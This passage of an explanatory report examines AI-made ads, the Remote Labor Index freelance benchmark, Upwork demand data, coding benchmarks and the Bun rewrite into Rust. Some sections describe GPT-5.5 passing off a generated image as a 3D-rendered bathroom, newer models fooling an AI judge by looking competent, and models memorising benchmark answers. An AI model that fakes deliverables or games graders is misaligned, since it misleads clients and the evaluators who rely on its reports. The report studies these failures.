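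- *CutAgent* (2026) describes a system that makes shopping videos. In a week-long test with 430 products and over 10 million views, the click rate was 1.12% with the untrained model. It reached 2.14% after the makers had trained the system on examples, rewarded it for videos that a program expected people to click on, and had it review its own work. That is 1,020 extra clicks per 100,000 views.
- *AgenticGen* (2026) reports a similar test in TikTok's advertising system. Training on real advertising results raised the click rate by 2.72% and the rate at which viewers went on to take the action the advertiser wanted by 2.63%, relative to an earlier version of the same system.
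- *Interactor* (2026) covers AI-written descriptions in search advertisements. A test across more than 140,000 advertisers raised advertising revenue by 0.74%, and the system has handled most of the platform's traffic since late May 2026.

These gains are quick progress, and *CutAgent*'s is larger than any lead over human work in the table, but they don't show how the videos would do against ones that a film crew shot. Still, a platform that earns money from advertising would be unlikely to give its main traffic to AI text that drove customers away.

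### When viewers notice the AI, or read a label

The advertisements in these live tests generally carried no AI label. To test whether looking artificial reduces clicks, Exner and colleagues asked five people to rate each of the 1,751 pictures in their matched sets, from definitely human-made to definitely AI-generated. About 59% of the AI pictures passed as human-made or left the raters unsure. These had a click rate of 0.79%, against 0.62% for the AI pictures that raters recognised. Among the pictures rated most human-looking, AI pictures got about a third more clicks than human-made ones with similar ratings. This advantage disappeared near the middle of the scale, and AI pictures did worse than human-made ones among those rated more artificial.

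This does not prove that viewers were reacting against AI. Human-made pictures that raters mistook for AI did worst, at 0.55%, so some of what looks artificial may simply be unattractive. Strong colours made people suspect AI, while large faces made them think a person had made the picture, although the AI tool tended to produce larger faces than human creators did. Image generators have improved greatly since 2023. But according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich, pictures from newer models still vary in how artificial they look, so it makes sense to keep rejecting the obviously artificial ones.

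NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* summarises a field experiment by Anindya Ghose and three colleagues, who compared experts' advertisements, experts' advertisements modified by AI, and advertisements made entirely by AI. The fully AI-made versions got up to 19% more clicks than the experts' versions, while the modified ones showed no significant gain. Ghose and his colleagues think that having to work within an existing design held the AI back. Telling viewers that AI had made an advertisement reduced its click rate by 31.5%.

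Labeling an AI advertisement would more than cancel its advantage. If an expert's advertisement gets 100 clicks, the best AI version gets 119 without a label and about 82 with one. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* connects the finding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires clear marking of AI content. The drop in clicks is stronger evidence that shoppers dislike AI advertising than surveys are, because it measures what people did.

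But the experiment seems to have been small. A vendor's blog post, Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, puts the experiment at 105,999 views. At Taboola's average click rate of 0.71%, that would mean only about 750 clicks across all the versions. The direction of the label result is believable, but advertisers should not expect to lose exactly 31.5%.

### What a click leaves out

Clicks can be counted easily and within hours, but more clicks don't necessarily mean more sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports that in experiments at an online retailer, AI-written marketing messages raised clicks by 3.08%. Sales rose by 1.6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the ad platform Taboola, Exner and colleagues found no significant effect of AI pictures on the share of clicks that led to a purchase.

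Click rates are an even weaker measure of a brand's long-run standing. At Taboola's average rate, about one view in 140 leads to a click. Someone who doesn't click may still remember the company's name when she needs a new boiler next year, or she may think the picture looked poorly made and trust the company less, and the click rate is the same either way. To detect these effects, a company has to measure memory, feelings or sales over months. System1's Star Rating is one attempt at a faster way to do this.

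An advertisement can even win clicks in ways that don't help the brand. *AI in disguise* (Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) shows four matched pairs of ads from the Taboola research, with headlines such as "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" and "New Small Electric Car For Seniors - The Price May Surprise You". Within each pair, the click rates of the AI-made and human-made versions differed by no more than a third of a percentage point, but click rates ranged from about 0.5% in one pair to nearly 2% in another. The offer and the headline probably explain most of that variation between pairs.

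The sameness that Ju and Aral found could also matter in ways that a test of a single campaign would not detect. A dull advertisement may still get its share of clicks when the others around it are varied, but if every company in a market uses the same tools, customers may stop being able to tell the companies apart.

### Why television is different

Gazebo sellers use performance advertising, in which a company pays for an immediate response, such as a click or an order. Most versions of an advertisement can fail without much loss, because the seller drops them after a few thousand views and spends the money on the winner. AI suits this approach well. Exner and colleagues found that smaller, less experienced advertisers gained the most from AI pictures. Companies that profit by buying cheap clicks and sending people to pages full of higher-paying advertisements did worse with AI pictures,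 presumably because they had already perfected their own methods.

The comparisons with human work at Taboola, Meta and the outdoor-activities company used still pictures or text, so a tie there is weak evidence about a 60-second television commercial. A national commercial has no link to click on, and a brand shows much the same film to everybody, so the whole country sees a bad one, as happened with McDonald's in the Netherlands. Saving money on production also matters less to a company that is spending heavily on airtime. Viewers watch for a minute instead of a second, so they have time to notice errors such as a truck gaining a wheel.

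The public is also much more likely to find out how a famous film was made. Journalists reported Coca-Cola's use of AI, but newspapers don't report that a gazebo advertisement used Stable Diffusion, so its picture can pass as a photograph.

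## Would a client accept a whole project done by AI?

Most of the advertising tests covered a single picture or a few lines of text, but a client who hires a freelancer usually wants a finished product. A company that orders a product video, for example, expects pictures, narration and music that fit together, in a file that plays, and one bad part can spoil the whole order.

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI can complete a whole project to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. The best AI agent's automation rate, the share of projects on which it matched or beat the professional, was 2.5% at the release and 15.8% in July 2026. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite these results, because the rate rose sixfold in about eight months but the best agent still failed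 84% of projects.

### How the index works

To collect projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped the ones they couldn't test properly. These included physical work such as local photography, work that takes time to show results, such as improving a site's search ranking, and work that is hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They advertised a job in each of the remaining 43 categories and paid freelancers an average of $41 for something they had already made. The 358 freelancers they recruited had completed an average of 89 earlier Upwork jobs.

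After discarding unsuitable material, the researchers had 240 projects in 23 categories, including games, video, graphic design, architecture, audio and data analysis. Most came from the Upwork freelancers, and the rest mainly from people whose work the researchers had found elsewhere online. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that AI developers can't train on them.

Each project has three parts: the client's brief, the files needed to do the job, and the professional's finished deliverable. The professionals reported their hours and price. The average project took 28.9 hours, but a few very long ones raise that average, and half took 11.5 hours or less. Half cost $200 or less. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000.

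To take the test, an AI agent receives the brief, the files and a list of the file formats that the evaluators can open. It works alone and hands in its files. An evaluator then studies the brief and the professional's deliverable, compares the AI's with it, and picks one of three verdicts:

- a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work;
- a reasonable client would accept it;
- a reasonable client would accept it, and it is better than the professional's.

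Three people judge each project separately, and the majority decides. Either of the two verdicts that accept the work counts towards the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues considered detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The evaluators can see which deliverable is the professional's, and this may have influenced some verdicts. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time just by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions get harder.

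### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The newer scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

| Date | AI agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
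| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Manus's six successes were mostly small jobs. They were worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, when the average project cost about $600.

Early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which put it at 16.1%. ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects, so 16.1% means evaluators had accepted 35. The 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and if Fable 5 had failed all of them, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators very probably finished the test and accepted three of the last 22.

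Fable 5's rate of 15.8% was measured before the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so it probably understates what the best agents can do in December 2026.

The rise since 2025 is due partly to better models and partly to better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software installed. By July 2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, video, sound and design. It could operate the programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot.

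The Center for AI Safety also added a "worker-critic loop" because agents tended to overrate their own work. One agent does the job, and a separate agent plays a demanding client, opening the files and checking them against the brief. The worker then revises until the critic has no more complaints or the money runs out. The Center reports that the loop improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

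Each AI had a budget of $50 per project, except Fable 5, which got $150 because it costs more to run. A client deciding whether to try AI first would have to consider that cost, since half of these projects cost $200 or less to begin with.

The jump from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore reflects both a better model and better conditions, and nobody has published a test that separates the two. Some evidence suggests that the model matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 with the same tools and the same type of critic, although it had three times the budget.

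A client would have little reason to care about the distinction, because anyone can buy a similar set-up. It matters more for a forecast, because testers can only go from one hour to 24 hours once, and that part of the gain won't repeat.

### A ring, an advertisement and a floor plan

The failures of October 2025 were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the written reasons from about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%, with some deliverables having more than one fault. Some agents submitted eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that changed appearance from one view to the next.

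The few successes were mainly in sound, images and text. Agents matched or beat the professionals at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from backing music, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

By July 2026 the best agent's faults had become harder to see. The Center for AI Safety shows the professional's version of three projects next to the versions by GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

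In the first brief, a client wanted an engagement ring remodeled with a different stone, a marquise cut (a long oval with pointed ends) instead of a rectangular emerald cut. The job was to make a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a simple rounded shape that the Center calls "low-effort".

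In the second project, Skyline Tree Services wanted a 60-second animated advertisement. It supplied only a recorded voice-over, so the agent had to invent everything on screen, explain the company's tree-care process and make the company seem trustworthy. The newer models produced smoother animation that matched the voice-over more closely. The Center still judges that a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work, although it doesn't name a specific fault.

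The third client sent a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Of the three AI models, Fable 5 drew the most accurate plan and built the most detailed 3D model, but its work was not good enough either.

GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive bathroom picture, but it had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An architect makes such pictures from the model so that the client can see what the builders will build. If this client had asked to move the basin, there would have been no usable model to edit. Ana's bakeries had the same trouble when they asked for a small change and got back a poster with different bread.

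These three examples are not typical of everything Fable 5 made, since evaluators accepted 38 of its projects, but they show how close a failure can come to success. The automation rate measures how often AI replaces the freelancer completely, so it gives no credit for a near miss. If a jeweller could fix the prongs in an hour, Fable 5 would have saved most of the labour on the ring, but the index would still count the project as a failure. A freelancer who uses AI may save a lot of time on the 84% of projects that count as failures.

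### An AI judge that overrated AI work

Paying people to judge hundreds of deliverables is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate the job with an AI judge. The judge opened the professional's and the AI's files in real programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted a single cut-off for strictness until the judge accepted about 3% of the work of four older agents, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. Because the team set the cut-off to produce this match, the match is not evidence that the judge is accurate.

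The team then gave the AI judge work by two newer models that it had not seen. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.25% that people had accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the 8.33% that people had accepted. The judge's rate for Opus 4.8 was higher than Fable 5's actual rate.

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking which one is ahead. But it misjudged how well they performed in absolute terms, which is what a client cares about.

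The Center attributes this to AI judges having the same weaknesses as the AI workers they mark. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry, and today's agents are bad at using that kind of software. Newer models fooled the judge more often, which suggests they had improved faster at looking competent than at doing the job. The critic in the worker-critic loop is also an AI agent, so it probably misses some of the same faults.

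OpenAI has had a milder version of the problem with GDPval, its test of professional work. The Center notes that OpenAI's automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and that OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. So when a company reports that its AI's creative work passed review, it matters whether the reviewer was a person or an automated grader.

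### Longer jobs were not harder

Researchers often summarise a model's programming ability by how long a person would take to do the jobs it can reliably finish. This makes sense if jobs that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested that assumption by grouping the index's projects by how long they had taken the professional. The success rate did not fall as the jobs got longer, and may have risen slightly.

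The slight rise could be due to chance. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes, so four equal groups would have fewer than ten each on average. But if long jobs were much harder for AI, as they are in programming, there should be a clear drop even with so few successes.

One reason may be that a person's hours on these projects include a lot of manual work. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and attributed the long hours to "fiddly details". One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Software that places objects or writes notes in seconds doesn't need most of those hours, so they are a poor measure of how hard the job is for AI.

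AI agents have more trouble when they have to watch, listen or react. The Center's examples are writing down the notes of a recording and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly and current agents can't do well. Yet the same agents can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design, where a person would look at the result or try it out. This unevenness is the jagged frontier, and it fits Karpathy's argument that AI improves fastest where a computer can score every attempt.

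The unevenness makes planning difficult for a client or a small studio. A games studio can't just give AI the small jobs and keep the big ones, because AI might draw forty backgrounds well and then leave a bug that lets the player walk through a wall.

### Why GDPval gives much higher scores

In February 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, and the best on GDPval was 74%. Brand and Burnham report that experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to a human professional's on 60% of GDPval tasks and declared a tie on another 14%. The Remote Labor Index also counts a tie as a success, so ties don't explain the gap.

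Much of the difference between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results comes from the type of work. The 1,320 GDPval tasks come from the nine industries that contribute most to America's GDP. They mostly involve research and writing, and the result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or an email. In one, the manager of a medical-equipment account has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a private investigator has to combine two field reports into one for an insurance claim. AI models are far better at text than at video or 3D design, which dominate the Remote Labor Index.

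The GDPval tasks are also shorter, taking a person about seven hours compared with 29 for the index's projects. Experts wrote them for the test, whereas clients had paid for the index's projects. About 5% of the GDPval tasks have become easier because they assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an AI with web access can look up what happened.

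Both scores can therefore be right. By early 2026 AI could write many routine business documents about as well as a professional, but it could rarely deliver a whole multimedia project. The 74% is now old, and newer models have very likely passed it. Brand and Burnham thought GDPval was already close to being unable to distinguish between good models.

Brand and Burnham's objection that the tasks are tidier than real jobs applies to both tests, because much of an ordinary job is finding out what is wanted, dealing with colleagues and knowing the company's habits. They conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect professionals to hand more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

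Mazeika and colleagues are more willing to generalise. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have skills general enough to take on new jobs as they appear. But they concede that the index leaves out work such as tutoring and project management, which involves dealing with a client or a team, so even a perfect score would not show that AI had matched people at every kind of work.

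The objection is weaker for freelance commissions than for office jobs because, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge, a freelancer also starts with a brief and little knowledge of the client's business. The single-attempt format can even understate what AI can do. A client who disliked the ring's prongs could ask for better ones, and an agent that then delivered a good second version would satisfy the client but still fail the test. It is not known how often a round of comments would make a failed project acceptable, but this would be worth testing.

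*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI agents on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards staff expect of colleagues. The agents had to gather the background information themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In an earlier attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

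An AI's average score on a list of requirements can be much higher than the share of jobs it finishes. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, reports both. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only 45.9% of the tasks but had an average score of 77.4%, presumably because unfinished tasks earn some credit. Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Reports that quote only the average score make AI look closer to replacing freelancers than it is, since a client can't use an unfinished animation.

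### What clients do

All these evaluators were imagining what a client would accept. Upwork's records show what real clients ordered, but not whether they were happy with it.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that clients want AI in more kinds of project. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that job postings involving AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same category and month. Hourly rates for AI jobs were only 1.5% higher, but the hourly jobs took about 41% more hours in their first 90 days, so clients were paying mainly for more work.

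This seems to count against the idea that AI already does whole projects alone, because these clients were still paying people, and for more hours. But the comparison may reflect a selection effect, since a company that wants a chatbot connected to its booking system has a bigger job to offer than one that wants a few web pages, and may also have more money. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns its income from freelance contracts, so both benefit from the message that AI and freelancers work well together.

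Small jobs have fared worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance websites, reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025, the data company Vollna found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% over the year to early 2026, but average income per contract fell by 13%.

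The most careful evidence comes from Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Each type of work has an exposure score, which estimates the share of its tasks where a chatbot could cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. Siddiq and Zhang compared how the number of contracts for highly exposed and unexposed work changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A recession that hit every freelancer equally would not affect this comparison.

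Contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work. The gap was 9.6% over the last four quarters of the data, so the effect was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

Siddiq and Zhang also tested whether clients had begun to choose freelancers differently. They built a statistical model that uses each freelancer's profile, qualifications, past reviews and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer wins, and measured how much each factor contributes to the prediction. In the work most exposed to AI, the contribution of the skill indicators fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Some of the fall is automatic, because the contributions must add up to total demand, which was itself shrinking, but the contribution of price rose anyway. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients care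 less about who does the work because they expect AI to even out the quality of what freelancers deliver.

Siddiq and Zhang saw the profiles only as they stood in March 2026, so they couldn't see people who had closed their accounts. If many translators left, the true fall is larger. They also included only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022. This leaves out work that went to people who joined later, so the true fall could be smaller.

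### Why falling demand is weak evidence of equal quality

Clients may stop ordering from people because AI's work is now as good, or because it is worse but costs much less. Suppose a baker would earn an extra $230 from one of Ana's posters and an extra $100 from an AI poster. Ana charges $200 and the AI poster costs $1, so the baker would be $30 better off with Ana's poster and $99 better off with the AI poster. The baker stops hiring Ana, even though the AI poster brings in less than half as much business.

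The timing is also evidence against equal quality. Demand for exposed work had been falling for almost three years by October 2025, when the best agent still failed 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients who cut back in 2023 can't have been replacing freelancers with AI that delivered whole projects of that kind. They were probably using chatbots for translations and short texts, which make up little of the index, and accepting what they got or correcting it themselves. Clients who corrected a translation took over part of the translator's job.

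Demand for freelancers can fall for reasons unrelated to what AI can make. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that changes to Google's search are sending Upwork fewer new clients, and that the company's lower revenue forecast for 2026 assumes both faster automation and no improvement in the labour market. Siddiq and Zhang's comparison controls for causes that affect all types of work equally, but not for those that mainly affect one type. If Google also sends fewer readers to other websites, for example, their owners may order fewer articles, and writers would lose work regardless of how well AI writes.

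Clients had a lower opinion of AI than their spending suggested. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork data from the first half of 2025 in which managers trusted people, with or without AI, more than AI working alone, and the gap was widening. Those managers were judging much weaker models than today's, but the data show that orders can fall even when clients have a low opinion of AI's work.

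Some clients have paid for AI-made work and then paid a person to fix it. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a finding by The Guardian that listings for people to clean up AI-made work had risen by 87%. The number of these jobs could still be very small, so the increase is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Freelancers who take the jobs complain that clients offer too little, perhaps because the work already looks finished and clients expect the repair to be quick.

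## Is AI-written software good enough to keep?

A client can judge an animation on the day it arrives, but software takes longer to judge because its owner keeps adding features, closing security holes and adapting it to new devices, often for years. The Remote Labor Index provides little evidence about how easy AI-written software is to maintain, since its evaluators looked only at finished products.

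Suppose a bakery's online shop adds 20% tax to every price, and an AI agent has typed the number 20 into forty places in the code. Every price is right, so the shop passes any automatic test of its prices. An experienced programmer who read the code would send it back and ask for the rate to be stored once. If nobody reads it, the bakery discovers the problem when the tax changes, someone updates only 39 of the forty places, and some prices are wrong.

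Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain a project, or hard to change a year later. Most of the scores AI companies have advertised measure only whether the code passes tests.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

For a year and a half, the industry's usual measure of AI coding ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem began as a real bug report or request. The AI gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

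OpenAI put together SWE-bench Verified in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using it. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In one problem, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed. About 82 of the 500 problems in the full set were therefore close to impossible. An AI that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

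Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because developers train them on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description left out. Because faulty tests lowered scores and memorized answers raised them, a gain of a few points no longer showed that a model had become better at programming.

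Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, so OpenAI had something to gain by retiring the test. But the evidence also counts against OpenAI's own model, and Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed only the working tasks could score no more than about 70%, so the best one must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken tasks. Some faults do make a task easier, because the tests check so little of the requested feature that an unfinished fix can pass.

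### Would a maintainer accept the change?

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into a project's official version. METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

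The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much these decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore scored the AI against 68% instead of 100%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not fix the reported problem.

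The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and the changes were small (the human versions averaged 17 lines). Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. It also found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so the gap may have narrowed since. The lasting lesson is that test results can overstate how much code is good enough to merge, in this case by a factor of two.

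### How FrontierCode is scored

Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin, built a test around the maintainer's decision about whether to accept code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The instructions are short, and the AI has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

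The maintainer sorts each task's requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of requirements it meets, using weights the maintainer set. Ordinary tests check that the code works, an automatic check limits how much unrelated code the AI may touch, and a language model judges style. The AI's own tests must also fail on the original broken code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug.

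One task was to add a function for printing all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line through the new function and the rest the old way. The output looks the same on screen, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, so the change scored zero.

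Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers per set of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3, an open model from China, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from 10.4 to 27.8 points on the harder test. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in the company's own comparison.

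The share of Fable 5.2's changes that a maintainer would accept is higher than its 49.1% score, because a change that clears every blocker still loses points for lesser faults. If such changes scored 80% on average, for example, about 61% of its changes would have cleared every blocker.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the result because it sells help with the weaknesses the test looks for. It also argues that AI programming is "far from solved". It keeps the tasks private, which stops models from memorising them but also stops outsiders from checking them. The test's standard may also be stricter than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found mistakes in the human version. Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors, but judging by METR's 68%, it would probably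 be well below 100%.

There are also reasons to trust it. Cognition's method penalises the kind of fault METR's maintainers complained about, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the AI consulted a source containing the solution.

### Two very large rewrites

Experienced engineers used to advise against rewriting a large program in another programming language, because it took a year or more and users saw no benefit in the meantime. In 2026, engineers using AI agents did it much faster.

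Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite the whole program in Rust.

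Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448. One copy translated each file, and two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for mistakes in the translation. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's work, so Sumner had to change their instructions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the translation took about two days, after which nothing ran and Claude had some 1,600 errors to fix. The new version then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million separate checks. Sumner merged it on the eleventh day, when all the tests passed.

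GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, also rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, 2026) gives the figures.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days until every test passed | About three and a half months |
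| People | One engineer | Mostly one engineer, backed by a team |
| AI cost | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

The engineers made the estimates in the last row themselves, and METR found in 2025 that programmers had misjudged their own speed, but that kind of error is unlikely to explain the gap between a year and 11 days. A fairer objection is that the 11 days and the $165,000 cover only the work up to the merge. The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out fourteen weeks later, on 20 August, though the team spent part of that time on new features.

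Sumner isn't a neutral witness either. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and he works there.

### What went wrong afterwards

By July, Sumner had counted 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version did a necessary piece of work inside an "assert", a line that checks that something is true. Zig always ran that work, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the finished product, so a feature that refreshes web pages during development stopped working for some users. The feature had worked in every trial version, where the line was still present.

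Sumner lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes, compared with those 19. Building one sample project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new one.

Prisma, a company that runs customers' software on Bun, confirmed the improvement by running the same script on both versions. The old version leaked memory until it passed 900 MB at around the 96th repetition, while the new one never went above about 118 MB in 4,096 repetitions. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is evidence that the rewritten Bun was already running on a very large number of computers, though few users seem to have noticed.

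Tero Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun since 2022, was much less happy with the rewrite. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, he lists release dates that Sumner announced and missed from 7 July onwards. He also argues that the new code has too many blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer can bypass some of Rust's memory protection, to deliver the safety that was the reason for the move. Sumner puts the unsafe share at about 4% of the code. The other 96% has protection the Zig version never had, which is a real gain, though a smaller one than the word "Rust" might lead a customer to expect.

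*Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed 202 issues within about two weeks of the release. That count doesn't separate faults caused by the rewrite from old ones, and *Bun 1.4* (2026) had itself fixed over 2,900 issues. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log of moving two small projects to the new version, records four things that broke. In one case, the new version rejected a badly formatted settings file that the old one had accepted. The developer fixed all four with small corrections to the projects' own files, and the breakages look more like changes to Bun's rules than mistakes in translation.

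### Why copying is easier than designing

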